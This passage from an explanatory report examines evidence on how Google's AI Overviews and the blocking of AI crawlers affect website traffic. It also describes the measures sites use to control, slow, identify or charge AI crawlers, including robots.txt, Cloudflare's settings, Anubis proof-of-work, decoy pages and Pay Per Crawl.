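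Pew also didn't know which searches had produced an overview. It had only the addresses people had visited, so it ran every search again in April. Some results had probably changed by then, which would put some searches in the wrong group and normally make the gap look smaller than it was.

Google told MediaPost that Pew's study used a "flawed methodology" and queries that did not represent search traffic. Search Engine Journal called the sample too small. That objection is weak because tens of thousands of searches are enough to distinguish 8% from 15%, and Pew used a panel recruited by postal address to resemble the US population. But all participants had agreed to install tracking software, and the results may not apply outside the United States. Pew's Aaron Smith replied that web analytics firms had reached broadly similar findings, according to a BBC report quoted in Pixel Envy's *That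 Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately*.

Google also said it had seen no significant drop in total web traffic. This could be true even if Pew is right, because total clicks would stay the same if people made 25% more searches and clicked 20% less often on each. According to EMARKETER's *Google denies that AI Overviews harm referral traffic, but data says otherwise*, Google says the remaining clicks are also better, with more people staying on the page instead of going straight back to the results.

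### A randomised experiment

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested these claims with a browser extension that American volunteers used for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension randomly assigned people to two groups, leaving Google Search unchanged for 396 and hiding AI Overviews from 374. Where it hid an Overview, it moved the other results up to fill the space, and more than 95% of people in both groups said they had noticed no change or were unsure. Because assignment was random, differences in what the two groups searched for are unlikely to explain the result.

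Overviews appeared, or would have appeared, on 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked 0.38 ordinary links per search if they saw the overview and 0.61 if they did not. Of those searches, 72% ended without such a click when people saw the overview, compared with 54% when they did not. On searches that triggered no overview, where the extension changed nothing, the two groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66). A June revision put the fall in clicks at 39.8%, according to PPC Land.

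Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference, though Google may place them there for different kinds of searches. The first three ordinary results lost the most clicks.

The experiment supports neither of Google's arguments. The two groups made about the same number of searches, so extra searching did not make up for the lost clicks. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen report that people who saw overviews stayed no longer on the pages they opened and were no less likely to go straight back. Links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8% of all clicks.

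Google's total referrals would fall by less than 38%, because most searches had no overview. If those searches are unaffected, the averages work out as follows:

```
With overviews:     0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.525 clicks per search
Without overviews:  0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.622 clicks per search
```

This is a fall of about 16%. The figure could be different on phones, since everyone in the experiment used Chrome on a desktop computer. The volunteers also came from a site that pays people to take part in research. A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, and clicked through to websites even less. But many people in that group dropped out or installed software to escape AI Mode, so those who stayed were probably not typical.

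The experiment also doesn't show what one publisher would gain by opting out of AI Overviews. Google could still write an overview from other sites' pages, and Agarwal and Sen expect that this overview would keep most people from clicking.

### Wikipedia and difference-in-differences

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, estimated how many visits Wikipedia lost to Google's AI Overviews. They compared English articles with the German and French versions of the same articles, because Google gave AI Overviews to all American users in May 2024 but did not begin introducing them in the European Union until March 2025.

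Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Here is an invented example with one article:

| Edition | Visits before | Visits after | Change in visits | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,000 | 900 | −100 | −10% |
| German | 200 | 190 | −10 | −5% |

Without AI Overviews, visits to the English article would presumably have fallen by 5%, as visits to the German article did, to 950. The actual number was 900, so the overviews reduced visits by an estimated 5.3%.

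The estimate depends on the assumption of parallel trends, that traffic to the two editions would have changed by the same percentage if Google had not introduced the overviews. This assumption would fail if, for example, English speakers had taken up chatbots faster than German speakers at the same time.

The study covers about half a million articles in each pair of languages from December 2023 to December 2024 and counts only visits that came directly from search engines. English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. The estimated loss based on both comparisons is about 100 million visits a month.

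Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan tested the parallel-trends assumption in several ways. They found no significant effect when they used March 2024 as a false start date for AI Overviews, as expected if nothing had changed yet. But the gap between the editions had varied somewhat from month to month before May. The German result holds if later monthly shifts unrelated to AI Overviews were at most 40% as large as the biggest one before May, and the French result holds up to 35%. Shifts as large as the biggest earlier one could therefore explain the estimated fall without any effect from AI Overviews.

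The estimate also depends on which Wikipedia edition the researchers use for comparison. Relative to Japanese Wikipedia, search visits to English Wikipedia fell by 16.5% up to July 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan treat this only as support for the direction of the effect, because Japanese Wikipedia has a different audience and the comparison covers a shorter period.

An earlier version of the study, from February 2026, put the loss at about 15%. It counted all page views, not just those from search, and compared English with Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. It also compared changes in the number of views instead of percentage changes, which makes a large difference when one edition is much larger than the others. In the invented example, this method would set the English article's expected loss at 10 visits, the number the German article lost, and attribute the other 90 lost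 visits to AI Overviews. The estimated loss would be about 9% instead of 5.3%.

The February data show the same problem. Average daily views fell 17% for English articles, from 1,458 to 1,216, and 14% for articles in the other four languages, from about 153 to 133. Subtracting the other languages' loss of about 21 views from the English loss of 242 leaves 221 views, or 15% of the original English figure, but comparing the percentages gives a loss of only about 4%. The Hindi and Indonesian editions lost a larger share of their views than the English edition.

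The later estimate of about 5% is therefore more credible, and it fits reasonably well with the experiment. It is an average over all search visits to English Wikipedia, including many from people outside the United States and from searches that produced no overview, so the loss on searches that did produce one must have been larger. The total loss may be larger too, because some of the missing visitors would have read other articles too.

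The evidence for news sites is weaker. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers whose referrals from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025 were a median of 10% lower than a year earlier. The survey has no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed to the fall.

### Large publishers that blocked AI crawlers

Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, studied 30 large news sites, including CNN, the New York Times and the BBC. Archived copies of the sites' robots.txt files showed that 24 had disallowed OpenAI's crawlers, mostly in the second half of 2023. Because the sites blocked the crawlers at different times, the researchers could compare sites that had blocked them with sites that had not yet done so.

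The traffic data came mainly from Similarweb and Comscore. Similarweb estimates total visits, which may include some by bots. Comscore records desktop browsing by a panel of American households, so it counts only people, but it captures far fewer visits.

The first version of the study, from December 2025, found a much larger loss than the revision of April 2026.

| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
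|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Sites that blocked later | Sites that blocked later or never |
| Traffic measured by | Month | Week |
| Period after blocking | All available months | First six weeks |
| Change in total visits | −23% | About −7% |
| Change in the household panel | −14% | A fall, but imprecise |

The new comparison group probably explains part of the change. The first version left out the six sites that never blocked AI crawlers, so its comparison group shrank each time another site blocked them. Most of the sites had done so by the end of 2023, so estimates for later months depended on a few publishers. If one of those had an unusually good month, blocking would have looked more harmful than it was. The six sites that never blocked can be used for comparison in every month.

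The shorter period also matters because an average over many months is more likely than one over six weeks to include the effects of other events that affected blockers and non-blockers differently, such as an election or a new paywall. The two versions differ in several ways, so the published results don't show how much each change contributed.

### Did blocking cause the loss?

Zhao and Berman suggest that a publisher that blocks AI crawlers appears less often in AI answers, so fewer people see its name and visit its site. This is possible, but a 7% loss within six weeks seems too large and too quick for this explanation. Even in December 2025, chatbots brought less than 1% of publishers' page views. Most of the lost visits would therefore have to be from people who would have seen a publisher's name in an AI answer and later reached its site some other way. Blocking a training crawler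 also can't remove a publisher's articles from a model already trained on them. The study has no direct data on visits from AI services to test this explanation.

Crawlers may have made some of the missing visits, if Similarweb's estimates included crawler traffic. The household panel should show whether fewer people visited, but its revised estimate is too imprecise to confirm that they did.

Publishers also chose when to block AI crawlers. A publisher that expected to lose readers, or was about to put more articles behind a paywall, might have blocked crawlers as part of the same plan. Its traffic would then have fallen even without the block.

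Two checks make this less likely. In the first version, traffic to the blocking sites did not diverge significantly from the comparison group before the block. The revision also checked for other robots.txt changes made at the same time as the block and found that no site had changed its rules for Googlebot or Bingbot. But a paywall or a redesign would not appear in robots.txt, and a publisher can act on an expected decline before it shows up in the traffic.

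The 24 sites' decisions to block were also not all independent. MarketWatch, the New York Post and the US edition of the Sun all belong to News Corp, and all three added rules for the same archive crawlers when they blocked AI crawlers. A change in News Corp's strategy could have affected traffic to all three.

Large publishers may have lost some visits soon after blocking AI crawlers, but this evidence does not show a lasting loss. It also gives no sign that blocking brought readers back. The data mostly predate the wide use of AI search, so blocking could reduce visits more today, when more people find articles through AI assistants.

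### What this means for smaller sites

The first version of the study also covered the 500 news sites with the most visits in the household panel. The results varied greatly with the size of the site:

| Visits per day in the panel | Estimated change after blocking | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | −9% | −15% to −4% |
| 1 to 10 | +60% | +46% to +76% |
| Fewer than 1 | +26% | −22% to +104% |

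A 60% gain is hard to believe, since blocking a crawler wouldn't bring in that many readers. These sites probably differed from the comparison group in some other way. For the smallest sites in the study, the data are consistent with anything from losing a fifth of their visits to doubling them. Even these are among the 500 most visited news sites in the panel, so the results don't show the effect on a recipe blog or a local museum.

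The evidence on AI Overviews applies more directly to small sites, because the experiment counted clicks to websites of every kind. The loss for any one site depends on what its readers search for and where it ranks. A site that usually comes first for factual questions has many more clicks to lose than one that usually comes eighth. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* reports that the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90% following the introduction of AI Overviews, though a single case can't show how much of the fall the overviews caused.

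A small site could run its own difference-in-differences test by disallowing AI crawlers in one folder and leaving another open. Watanabe and Nakayashiki used a similar design in an earlier study of glasp.co, comparing changed content with an unchanged part of the site. They found the evidence that the changes increased ChatGPT referrals suggestive but not conclusive.

Most small sites have too few visitors for such a test. If a site gets 1,000 visits a week, half to each folder, and the owner counts visits for six weeks before the block and six weeks after, each of the four counts would be about 3,000. Chance alone would then give the result a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. This is as large as the effect estimated for big publishers, and real traffic varies more than chance alone would predict.

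Visits that already come from AI services are easier to count. If 5 of the site's 1,000 weekly visits come from ChatGPT, the site can directly lose about 5 visits a week by blocking OpenAI's crawlers, plus any from ChatGPT that arrive without a header or tag.

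## Technical measures sites have adopted and how well they work

In September 2026, 17% of the sites on Cloudflare's network refused AI training, while fewer than 1% refused search crawlers, according to *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026). Site owners can refuse crawlers in robots.txt, but this stops only the crawlers that obey it. They can also block requests, if the site can recognise the crawler sending them. Scrapers that use browser names and home internet connections often get past both measures, so some sites make every new visitor's browser solve a puzzle before loading a page, which also delays human visitors.

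### Rules in robots.txt

A robots.txt rule takes minutes to write and has no direct effect on human visitors. It works on most training crawlers from large companies, as the experiments above found, but not reliably on user-triggered fetchers such as ChatGPT-User. Anyone who disguises a scraper has little reason to make it check the file.

Few sites outside publishing use robots.txt to restrict AI crawlers. Mehri and colleagues randomly sampled 600 business software and financial technology companies backed by Y Combinator, an American startup investor. On 7 October 2026 they checked each company's robots.txt and got usable results from 569 sites. They then worked out which rules applied to 14 AI crawlers on six common pages, such as the home page and the price list.

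| What the site's robots.txt does | Sites | Share of 569 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names at least one AI crawler | 102 | 17.9% | 15.0–21.3% |
| Blocks at least one training crawler | 18 | 3.2% | 2.0–4.9% |
| Blocks a training crawler but no AI search crawler | 15 | 2.6% | 1.6–4.3% |
| Blocks at least one AI search crawler | 3 | 0.5% | 0.2–1.5% |

Most of the files that name an AI crawler don't block it. GPTBot appears by name in 98 files, but only 11 sites block it on any of the six pages. A survey that counted every mention as a block would report almost nine times the actual number.

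Some site owners invite AI crawlers. Kellenberger (2026), of the Swiss web host Cyberdine Systems, writes that the company allows each AI crawler by name in its robots.txt because it wants to appear in AI answers. Over ten days in September 2026, its server log recorded 3,295 fetches by training and index crawlers, 169 user-triggered fetches and no visitors from AI services. Kellenberger had not decided whether to change the policy, since a reader may remember a company's name from an AI answer without clicking.

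Blocking is probably more common elsewhere than on the startup sites, whose pages are mostly marketing and documentation that the companies want people to find. The researchers also sell a service that measures visibility in AI answers. Publishers have more to protect, and 24 of the 30 large news sites in Zhao and Berman's study had disallowed OpenAI's crawlers. Mehri and colleagues also cite a study that found reputable news sites restrict AI bots far more often than misinformation sites do. If crawlers obey those rules, the text they collect could contain less reporting from reputable sites.

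Few popular sites blocked AI crawlers in mid-2025. Only 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains had a robots.txt file, and 7.8% of those files disallowed GPTBot, according to *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*, a summary of a Cloudflare post. That is about 2.9% of the 10,000 domains. In early 2026, GPTBot was still the AI crawler that sites disallowed most often, ahead of CCBot and ClaudeBot, according to TechnologyChecker's analysis. Among the startups, Bytespider was blocked most often, by 15 sites.

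### Signals about how a page may be used

A robots.txt rule controls which pages a crawler may fetch, but many owners want to allow the fetch and restrict what happens afterwards. Cloudflare (2025) introduced Content Signals for this purpose in September 2025. A site adds a line to robots.txt with separate preferences for search, use as input to an AI answer, and AI training. Lee and Becker give the version that Cloudflare now writes for customers who let it manage the file:

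```
User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes,ai-train=no,use=reference
Allow: /
```

Here every crawler may fetch every page and use it for search, but not for training. The `use` field, which Cloudflare began testing in July 2026, limits what a bot may keep and reshare. Under `immediate`, a bot may interact with the page but not store anything. Under `reference`, it may index the page, quote excerpts and link back, and under `full` it may also summarise and reproduce the page.

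Mehri and colleagues found a Content-Signal line on 26 of the 569 startup sites (4.6%), more than the number that blocked a training crawler. They did not test whether any AI company reads the line, and server logs would not show this because a fetch for search looks the same as a fetch for training. Lee and Becker say that a bot Cloudflare catches abusing the signals will lose its "Verified" status and therefore its access to many sites.

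An IETF working group is drafting a similar line, `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) also lets the server send this preference as a header with each response, so it can apply to a single image or document.

The signal with the clearest support from AI companies is the shared robots.txt entry that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed in October 2026. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* points out several limits:

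- The draft has no formal standing at the IETF and lapses on 3 May 2027 unless someone revises it.
- The entry does nothing about pages that companies have already collected.
- Meta has called it "an important step" but has not committed to honouring it.
- OpenAI promises to apply it to "foundational generative AI training", which may be narrower than the draft's definition of training.

The entry also does little to reduce server load. The draft allows a crawler that collects pages only for training to skip those it can't use, but doesn't require it to. Mixed-use crawlers will still fetch pages for search.

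Microsoft previously read sites' AI training preferences from two page tags, NOARCHIVE and NOCACHE, instead of from robots.txt. Rijo reports that sites relying on those tags will lose their Microsoft AI opt-out on 1 March 2027 unless they switch to the new controls.

### Rate limits and blocking

A rate limit caps the number of requests a client can make in a given time, usually by counting requests from each IP address. It works well against a crawler that uses a few addresses. Suppose a site allows 60 requests a minute from each address. If a crawler makes 600 requests a minute from one address, the server refuses 540 of them, but if the crawler spreads them over 600 addresses, the server refuses none.

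Several of the operators described above faced the second situation. On PatronView's worst day, each address made about ten requests, far fewer than a person makes when reading a site. A limit low enough to stop this traffic would lock out almost every reader. Even an ordinary limit can block people who share an address, as those in an office or on a mobile network often do.

A site or its CDN can also refuse a client based on its user agent, its IP address or behaviour that suggests automation. This works well if the crawler sends its real user agent, and it worked for PatronView against Claude-SearchBot and for Read the Docs. A blocked crawler may keep sending requests, as Amazon's did at PatronView, but sending a short refusal uses far fewer resources than serving a full page.

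More than 2.5 million websites were refusing AI training through Cloudflare by August 2025, using either a block or a robots.txt file that Cloudflare managed. This figure comes from sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), a summary of a Cloudflare post. In December 2025, Matthew Prince said that Cloudflare had blocked 416 billion AI bot requests since 1 July. That is about 2.7 billion a day, or roughly 0.04% of the traffic on Cloudflare's network, which averaged 81 million requests a second that year.

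The share of sites that each crawler reaches is a more informative measure of blocking than the number of blocked requests. A crawler that retries all day adds thousands of requests to that number, while one that gives up after a single refusal adds only one, so the total doesn't measure how much crawling the blocks prevented. GPTBot's share fell from 35.46% to 28.97% of the sites Cloudflare examined in the year to mid-2025, as more customers blocked it. Bytespider's traffic fell by 71.45% in the year after Cloudflare introduced a one-click block, although ByteDance may also have chosen to crawl less.

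Blocking shuts out more human visitors when the site can't identify the scraper. An owner with mostly local readers may accept country blocks like PatronView's, but a research archive with readers around the world would shut out more of its readers. Blocks can also reduce traffic indirectly by keeping a site out of AI answers, though the evidence for a lasting loss is weak.

### Cloudflare's changing defaults

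Cloudflare's default settings can affect more sites than most owners' individual decisions because so many sites use its service. Cloudflare first let customers block AI crawlers in 2023, but only crawlers that obeyed robots.txt, according to TechYes' *Cloudflare block ai crawlers default*. In July 2024 it added a one-click option to block all the AI bots it could detect, and a year later more than a million customers had turned it on.

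On 1 July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new domains, unless the owner allowed them. The setting covered bots that crawled only for training. Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot could still reach these sites.

On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare replaced the single option with separate settings for Search, Agent and Training. For each, an owner could allow the bots, block them everywhere or block them only on pages with ads. Lee and Becker explained that an ad is a sign that the owner wants a person to see the page. They announced two further changes for 15 September:

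- On new domains, Cloudflare would block Training and Agent bots on pages with ads by default, and allow Search bots everywhere.
- A crawler that combined search with training would have to satisfy the owner's settings for both. Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot would therefore lose access wherever an owner had blocked Training, including through the older one-click option.

The second change would have had serious consequences for sites that depend on Google. If it had applied to every Cloudflare site that refused training, Google could no longer have crawled 17% of the sites on the network. Owners could avoid this by confirming an exception in their settings before the deadline, but many owners of small sites would probably have missed the notice.

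#### Why a mixed-use crawler forces the choice

A CDN can verify that a request comes from Googlebot, but it can't determine from the request whether Google will use the page for search, training or both. It can only allow or block the request, and blocking it also keeps the page's current text out of Google's search index. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search, so a site owner can block GPTBot and still allow OAI-SearchBot.

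Cloudflare wants companies to use separate crawlers for search and AI training, as OpenAI does. A site can opt out of Google's training without leaving its search results by disallowing Google-Extended in robots.txt, although Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, has said it can't. But the site has to trust Google to respect that preference, because Googlebot collects pages for both uses. With OpenAI, the site can block the training crawler, GPTBot, on its own server.

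Prince's concern about competition is easier to support. He said in December 2025 that Google saw 3.2 times as many web pages as OpenAI and 4.8 times as many as Anthropic or Meta. Few site owners can risk blocking Googlebot, so Google can collect pages from sites that block its competitors' crawlers.

#### The plan's withdrawal

Cloudflare began to back down in August 2026. Ipregistry's *Cloudflare's AI Blocks Are Breaking Googlebot* dates reports of sites blocking Googlebot to 4 August, six weeks before the planned change. Cloudflare later said that its training blocks had not applied to mixed-use crawlers before 15 September, so these sites may have blocked Googlebot for another reason, such as the owner's firewall rules. Ipregistry sells data for classifying IP addresses and presents the problem as one its product can solve.

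On 21 August, Cloudflare announced a compromise. An owner could choose to "disallow" training, and Cloudflare would write this preference into the site's robots.txt while still letting some mixed-use crawlers in. Lee, in *Say it once*, sets four conditions for those crawlers:

1. They respect a refusal of training in robots.txt.
2. Their operator lets sites opt out of AI summaries.
3. The operator shows site owners which of their pages it made available for training, and how those pages performed in search.
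4. The operator can show publicly that refusing training does not harm a site's ordinary search results.

In the same post, Cloudflare replaced its planned defaults for new domains. It would set Training to "disallow" if the owner said that the site earned money from ads, and would otherwise add no blocks. The change also ended the default blocking that Cloudflare had introduced in July 2025, except on sites with ads.

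On 15 September, the day the original plan was due to take effect, Cloudflare released the finished version as "Disallow AI Training". It gave Google, Apple and Microsoft the label "Accountable", which lets their crawlers keep fetching pages for search. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes this as a model shared with the three companies. Rijo sets out what each setting now does:

| Training setting | Googlebot, Bingbot, Applebot | Training-only crawlers, such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot |
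|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disallow AI Training | Allowed, with a refusal of training in robots.txt | Blocked |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked | Blocked |

Cloudflare converted existing training blocks to the new "disallow" setting, so those sites stayed in Google Search. But the "Block" setting is now stricter, and an owner who selects it will also block Google.

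The compromise relies on promises that the companies have only partly carried out. Google and Apple already honour a refusal of training, but *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reported that Bing's support for the robots.txt rule was still pending. Microsoft promised support for early 2027 and later set 1 February as the date for the shared entry. Until then, Bing doesn't read the preference that a site publishes by selecting "Disallow AI Training". On the third condition, PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* found in August that no major operator offered page-by-page reports on training.

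### The British rule on Google

The *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), issued by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), requires Google to give publishers control over the use of their content in generative AI, attribute that content clearly, and report how people engage with it in AI features. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the rule covers personal blogs as well as newspapers.

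The CMA imposed the requirement on 3 June 2026, and its main obligations took legal force on 3 December, according to PPC Land. Also on 3 June, Google began testing a control that lets an owner remove a whole domain from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Engadget's *Google will allow websites to exclude themselves from AI search results* reports that the test started with a small group of British sites. Controls for individual pages are due on 3 March 2027.

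The rule does not make Google use separate crawlers, so Googlebot's load on servers stays the same. The rule also explains Google's opt-out from AI summaries, which was part of what Cloudflare obtained. Google announced the opt-out a month before Cloudflare threatened to block Googlebot, so the threat can't have been the reason for it.

### Proof-of-work challenges

Before sending a page, a site that uses proof of work gives the browser a small calculation that takes many attempts to solve, but the server can check the answer in one step. The site doesn't need to know who is visiting. The best-known tool of this kind is Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025 after Amazon's crawler overloaded Iaso's code server.

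The calculation uses SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a string of 64 characters, each of them a digit or a letter from a to f. Changing the text even slightly gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a way to predict the result without running the function. Anubis works as follows:

1. The server sends a page containing a random text, the challenge, and a short program in JavaScript.
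2. The program adds the number 0 to the challenge and calculates the SHA-256 string, then tries 1, 2, 3 and so on.
3. It stops when the string begins with a set number of zeros, usually four, and sends the winning number to the server.
4. The server repeats that one calculation to check the answer. It then gives the browser a cookie, a small stored file that lets it skip the challenge for about a week.

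Each character has 16 possible values, so the chance that any one attempt begins with four zeros is:

```
1/16 × 1/16 × 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/65,536
```

A browser therefore needs 65,536 attempts on average, and each extra zero multiplies this by 16. The next table shows the average wait on a laptop and an old phone, assuming the laptop makes 500,000 attempts a second and the phone makes 50,000.

| Zeros required | Average attempts | Laptop | Old phone |
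|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 0.13 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 2.1 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 6 | 16,777,216 | 34 seconds | 5.6 minutes |

Luck matters too. About one visitor in 20 will need more than three times the average number of attempts.

In March 2025, a GNOME administrator reported that the project's code site had received about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, and that only 3% had passed the challenge. He took this to mean that 97% of the traffic came from bots. The true share may have been lower, because people who closed the page or had JavaScript turned off would also have failed. Still, the tool served its purpose of keeping most requests away from the pages that take the most computing power to generate.

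The calculation itself costs too little to deter a determined scraper. If a scraper discards its cookies and solves a new four-zero challenge for each of a million pages, a processor core that makes 2 million attempts a second needs about nine hours. That costs roughly 45 cents at the $0.05 per core-hour in the hypothetical bill above. At 0.3 seconds per page, the site would spend 83 core-hours, or about $4, building those pages. A scraper that keeps its cookies pays much less.

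Security researcher Tavis Ormandy made a similar argument in August 2025. About 11,500 sites were known to use Anubis at the time, and he calculated that one computer could solve a challenge for each of them in about six minutes. The same month, Codeberg, a non-profit code host, reported that crawlers could now solve the challenges.

Anubis probably worked at first because most scrapers didn't run JavaScript, including some that could have. It becomes less effective as more scrapers start running it. Making the Anubis challenge harder would delay people with slow phones long before it hindered a scraper with fast servers, and some GNOME users had already reported waits of up to two minutes.

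Proof of work can also keep a site out of AI answers. None of the three services in the KAUST experiment read text that a page added with JavaScript, so their fetchers would probably receive the challenge instead of the article. A site owner can exempt crawlers whose IP addresses are public, as Anubis does by default for the main search engines, but cannot exempt a fetcher that looks like an ordinary browser.

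### Decoy pages

Decoy pages are meant to occupy or expose bots. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, released in March 2025, adds hidden links to a site's pages when it detects a suspicious crawler. The links lead to AI-generated pages about real scientific facts, which contain more links. People can't see the links, so a client that follows several in a row is almost certainly a bot, and Cloudflare can use that knowledge to recognise it on other sites.

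Nepenthes, a free program released in January 2025, is designed to waste crawlers' time by slowly serving them an endless maze of generated pages, which the site owner can fill with nonsense text. Its developer warns that a site using it will probably disappear from search results, because search crawlers can get caught in the maze too. Owners can reduce that risk by disallowing the maze in robots.txt, so that only bots that ignore the file enter it.

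Serving decoy pages slowly does little to a large crawler. If each decoy takes ten seconds, a crawler that fetches one page at a time can collect only 8,640 pages a day, but a crawler with 1,000 open connections loses 0.1% of its capacity for each one that gets stuck. The site also has to serve the decoys, so it saves resources only if they use fewer than the pages the crawler would otherwise have requested.

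Detection is the more promising use of decoys, though neither tool's maker published figures at launch for how much load the tool saved. A hidden link can identify a scraper that uses a real browser and solves every puzzle. It is less useful against scrapers that use each address only a few times, because they have often stopped using an address by the time the site can block it. Decoys rarely inconvenience people if the site also hides the links from screen readers.

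### Signed bot identities

Web Bot Auth lets a site confirm which company sent a request without relying on the user agent or a list of IP addresses. The bot's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website. The bot uses the secret key to sign each request, and the site checks the signature with the public one. A signed request carries three extra headers. In this invented example, dots stand for omitted text:

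```
Signature-Agent: "https://bot.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");created=1796461200;expires=1796461500;keyid="...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:...:
```

The signature covers the receiving site's name (`@authority`), so nobody can reuse it on another site. It also expires, in this case after five minutes. An impostor can still write "GPTBot" in the user agent but can't produce OpenAI's signature. If Common Crawl signed its requests, Manić could have told at once that the credential scanner on his site was not CCBot.

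OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT agent. Signing helps sites identify who runs bots that share a cloud provider's IP addresses, because the address alone doesn't show this. Lee and Becker propose that platforms running bots for other companies also use the existing Forwarded header to name the company behind each request and state how it will use the page.

A signature identifies a bot's operator but not its purpose, and operators who want to hide their scrapers won't sign. The scheme therefore can't stop the traffic that troubled SourceHut and kernel.org. If most legitimate bots signed, sites could treat unsigned automated traffic with more suspicion, but this could make the web harder to use for researchers, small developers and people who use unusual browsers for privacy. Lee and Becker acknowledge that such a system may not reach beyond users who can accept being identifiable.

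### Making crawling cheaper

Some sites try to reduce the cost of crawlers instead of stopping them. They could save the most by offering their content as a bulk download, so that crawlers don't need to fetch it page by page. The Linux kernel's history and Wikipedia's text are both available this way, and in April 2025 Wikimedia added a version of English and French Wikipedia formatted for machine learning. But crawlers still scrape both projects' web pages.

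Site owners can also reduce the number of pages a crawler finds. Online shops and databases often show the same content at many addresses and mark the main one with a "canonical" tag in the HTML. In April 2026, Cloudflare began offering to redirect verified training crawlers from duplicate or outdated pages to the main one. Cloudflare's *AI Crawl Control* says that people, search engine crawlers and AI search agents still see the original page.

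For example, a shop with 1,000 products and 20 sorting options per product has 20,000 addresses. If a crawler follows the redirects and remembers what it has already fetched, it needs to fetch only 1,000 full pages, or 95% fewer. The feature does not affect unidentified scrapers and is not available on Cloudflare's free plan. Willison got a similar result at no cost by switching off the filters that had generated the extra pages.

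Markdown versions of pages save less for the site than for the AI company. Markdown is plain text with simple marks for headings and links, without the code that controls a page's appearance. In February 2026, Cloudflare began converting pages to Markdown for bots that request it. It found that one of its own blog posts shrank by about 80%, measured in tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

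An 80% cut in bytes would reduce the hypothetical site's monthly bandwidth bill for text from $40 to $8. The $21 for processor time would not change, because the server still has to build the HTML page before Cloudflare can convert it to Markdown. A site that stores ready-made Markdown files could save on both bandwidth and processor time, but it may save nothing on requests from OpenAI, whose service rejected Markdown files in the KAUST tests.

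Telling crawlers which pages have not changed could save more, since so much crawling goes to unchanged pages. Besides sending the 304 response, a site can list its pages in a sitemap file, with the date each one last changed. It can also use IndexNow, which Microsoft and Yandex launched in 2021, to notify search engines when a page changes.

In the archive described earlier, a crawler that relied on accurate sitemap dates could fetch the 2,000 pages that change each month and skip the other 98,000. This would save money for both the site and the crawler's operator, so they have a shared interest in it, unlike with blocking. But the site can't get this saving unless crawlers cooperate. None of the AI search services that Chen and colleagues tested sent conditional requests, and many sitemaps contain wrong dates, which gives crawlers a reason to check the pages anyway. Google says it uses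 these dates only if they have been consistently accurate.

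## Charging AI companies for access to pages

In November 2026 a website could charge AI crawlers as little as $0.001 per page through Cloudflare, while OpenAI was reportedly paying the newspaper group News Corp about $50 million a year under a contract. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) gives both figures. The largest publicly known payments come from contracts like News Corp's. Cloudflare has not named any crawler that pays by the page.

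### How Pay Per Crawl works

The web's standards have long included the status code 402, "Payment Required", but hardly anyone used it. Cloudflare built a billing system around it, called Pay Per Crawl, and opened it to selected customers on 1 July 2025. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes how a sale works:

1. The AI company registers its crawler with Cloudflare and signs every request using Web Bot Auth, so that nobody else can run up charges in its name.
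2. The site owner sets a price per request and chooses, for each crawler, whether to allow it free of charge, charge it or block it.
3. When a crawler that has to pay requests a page, Cloudflare sends back a 402 response that contains the price but not the page.
4. The crawler can accept by repeating the request with the same price in a header.
5. Cloudflare checks the signature and the price, delivers the page and records a charge.

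In this invented example, a crawler buys one page for a cent:

```
Request 1     GET /rye-bread
Response 1    402 Payment Required    crawler-price: USD 0.01
Request 2     GET /rye-bread          crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01
Response 2    200 OK                  crawler-charged: USD 0.01
```

A crawler can skip the first exchange by stating the most it will pay. If it offers up to two cents for a page that costs one cent, it gets the page at once and pays one cent. If the page costs three cents, the crawler gets a 402 response.

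Cloudflare bills the AI company for its total charges at the end of each day, by card or bank account. Site owners manage their payments through Stripe, a payment processor, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025).

An owner can also choose "charge" for a crawler whose operator has no billing arrangement with Cloudflare. That crawler always gets a 402 response instead of the page, so the setting works as a block, except that the response includes a price. PPC Land reports that since August 2025 owners have also been able to add their own licensing instructions to the response. A site could send millions of 402 responses without earning anything, because each one is only an offer.

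### Who has paid for crawls

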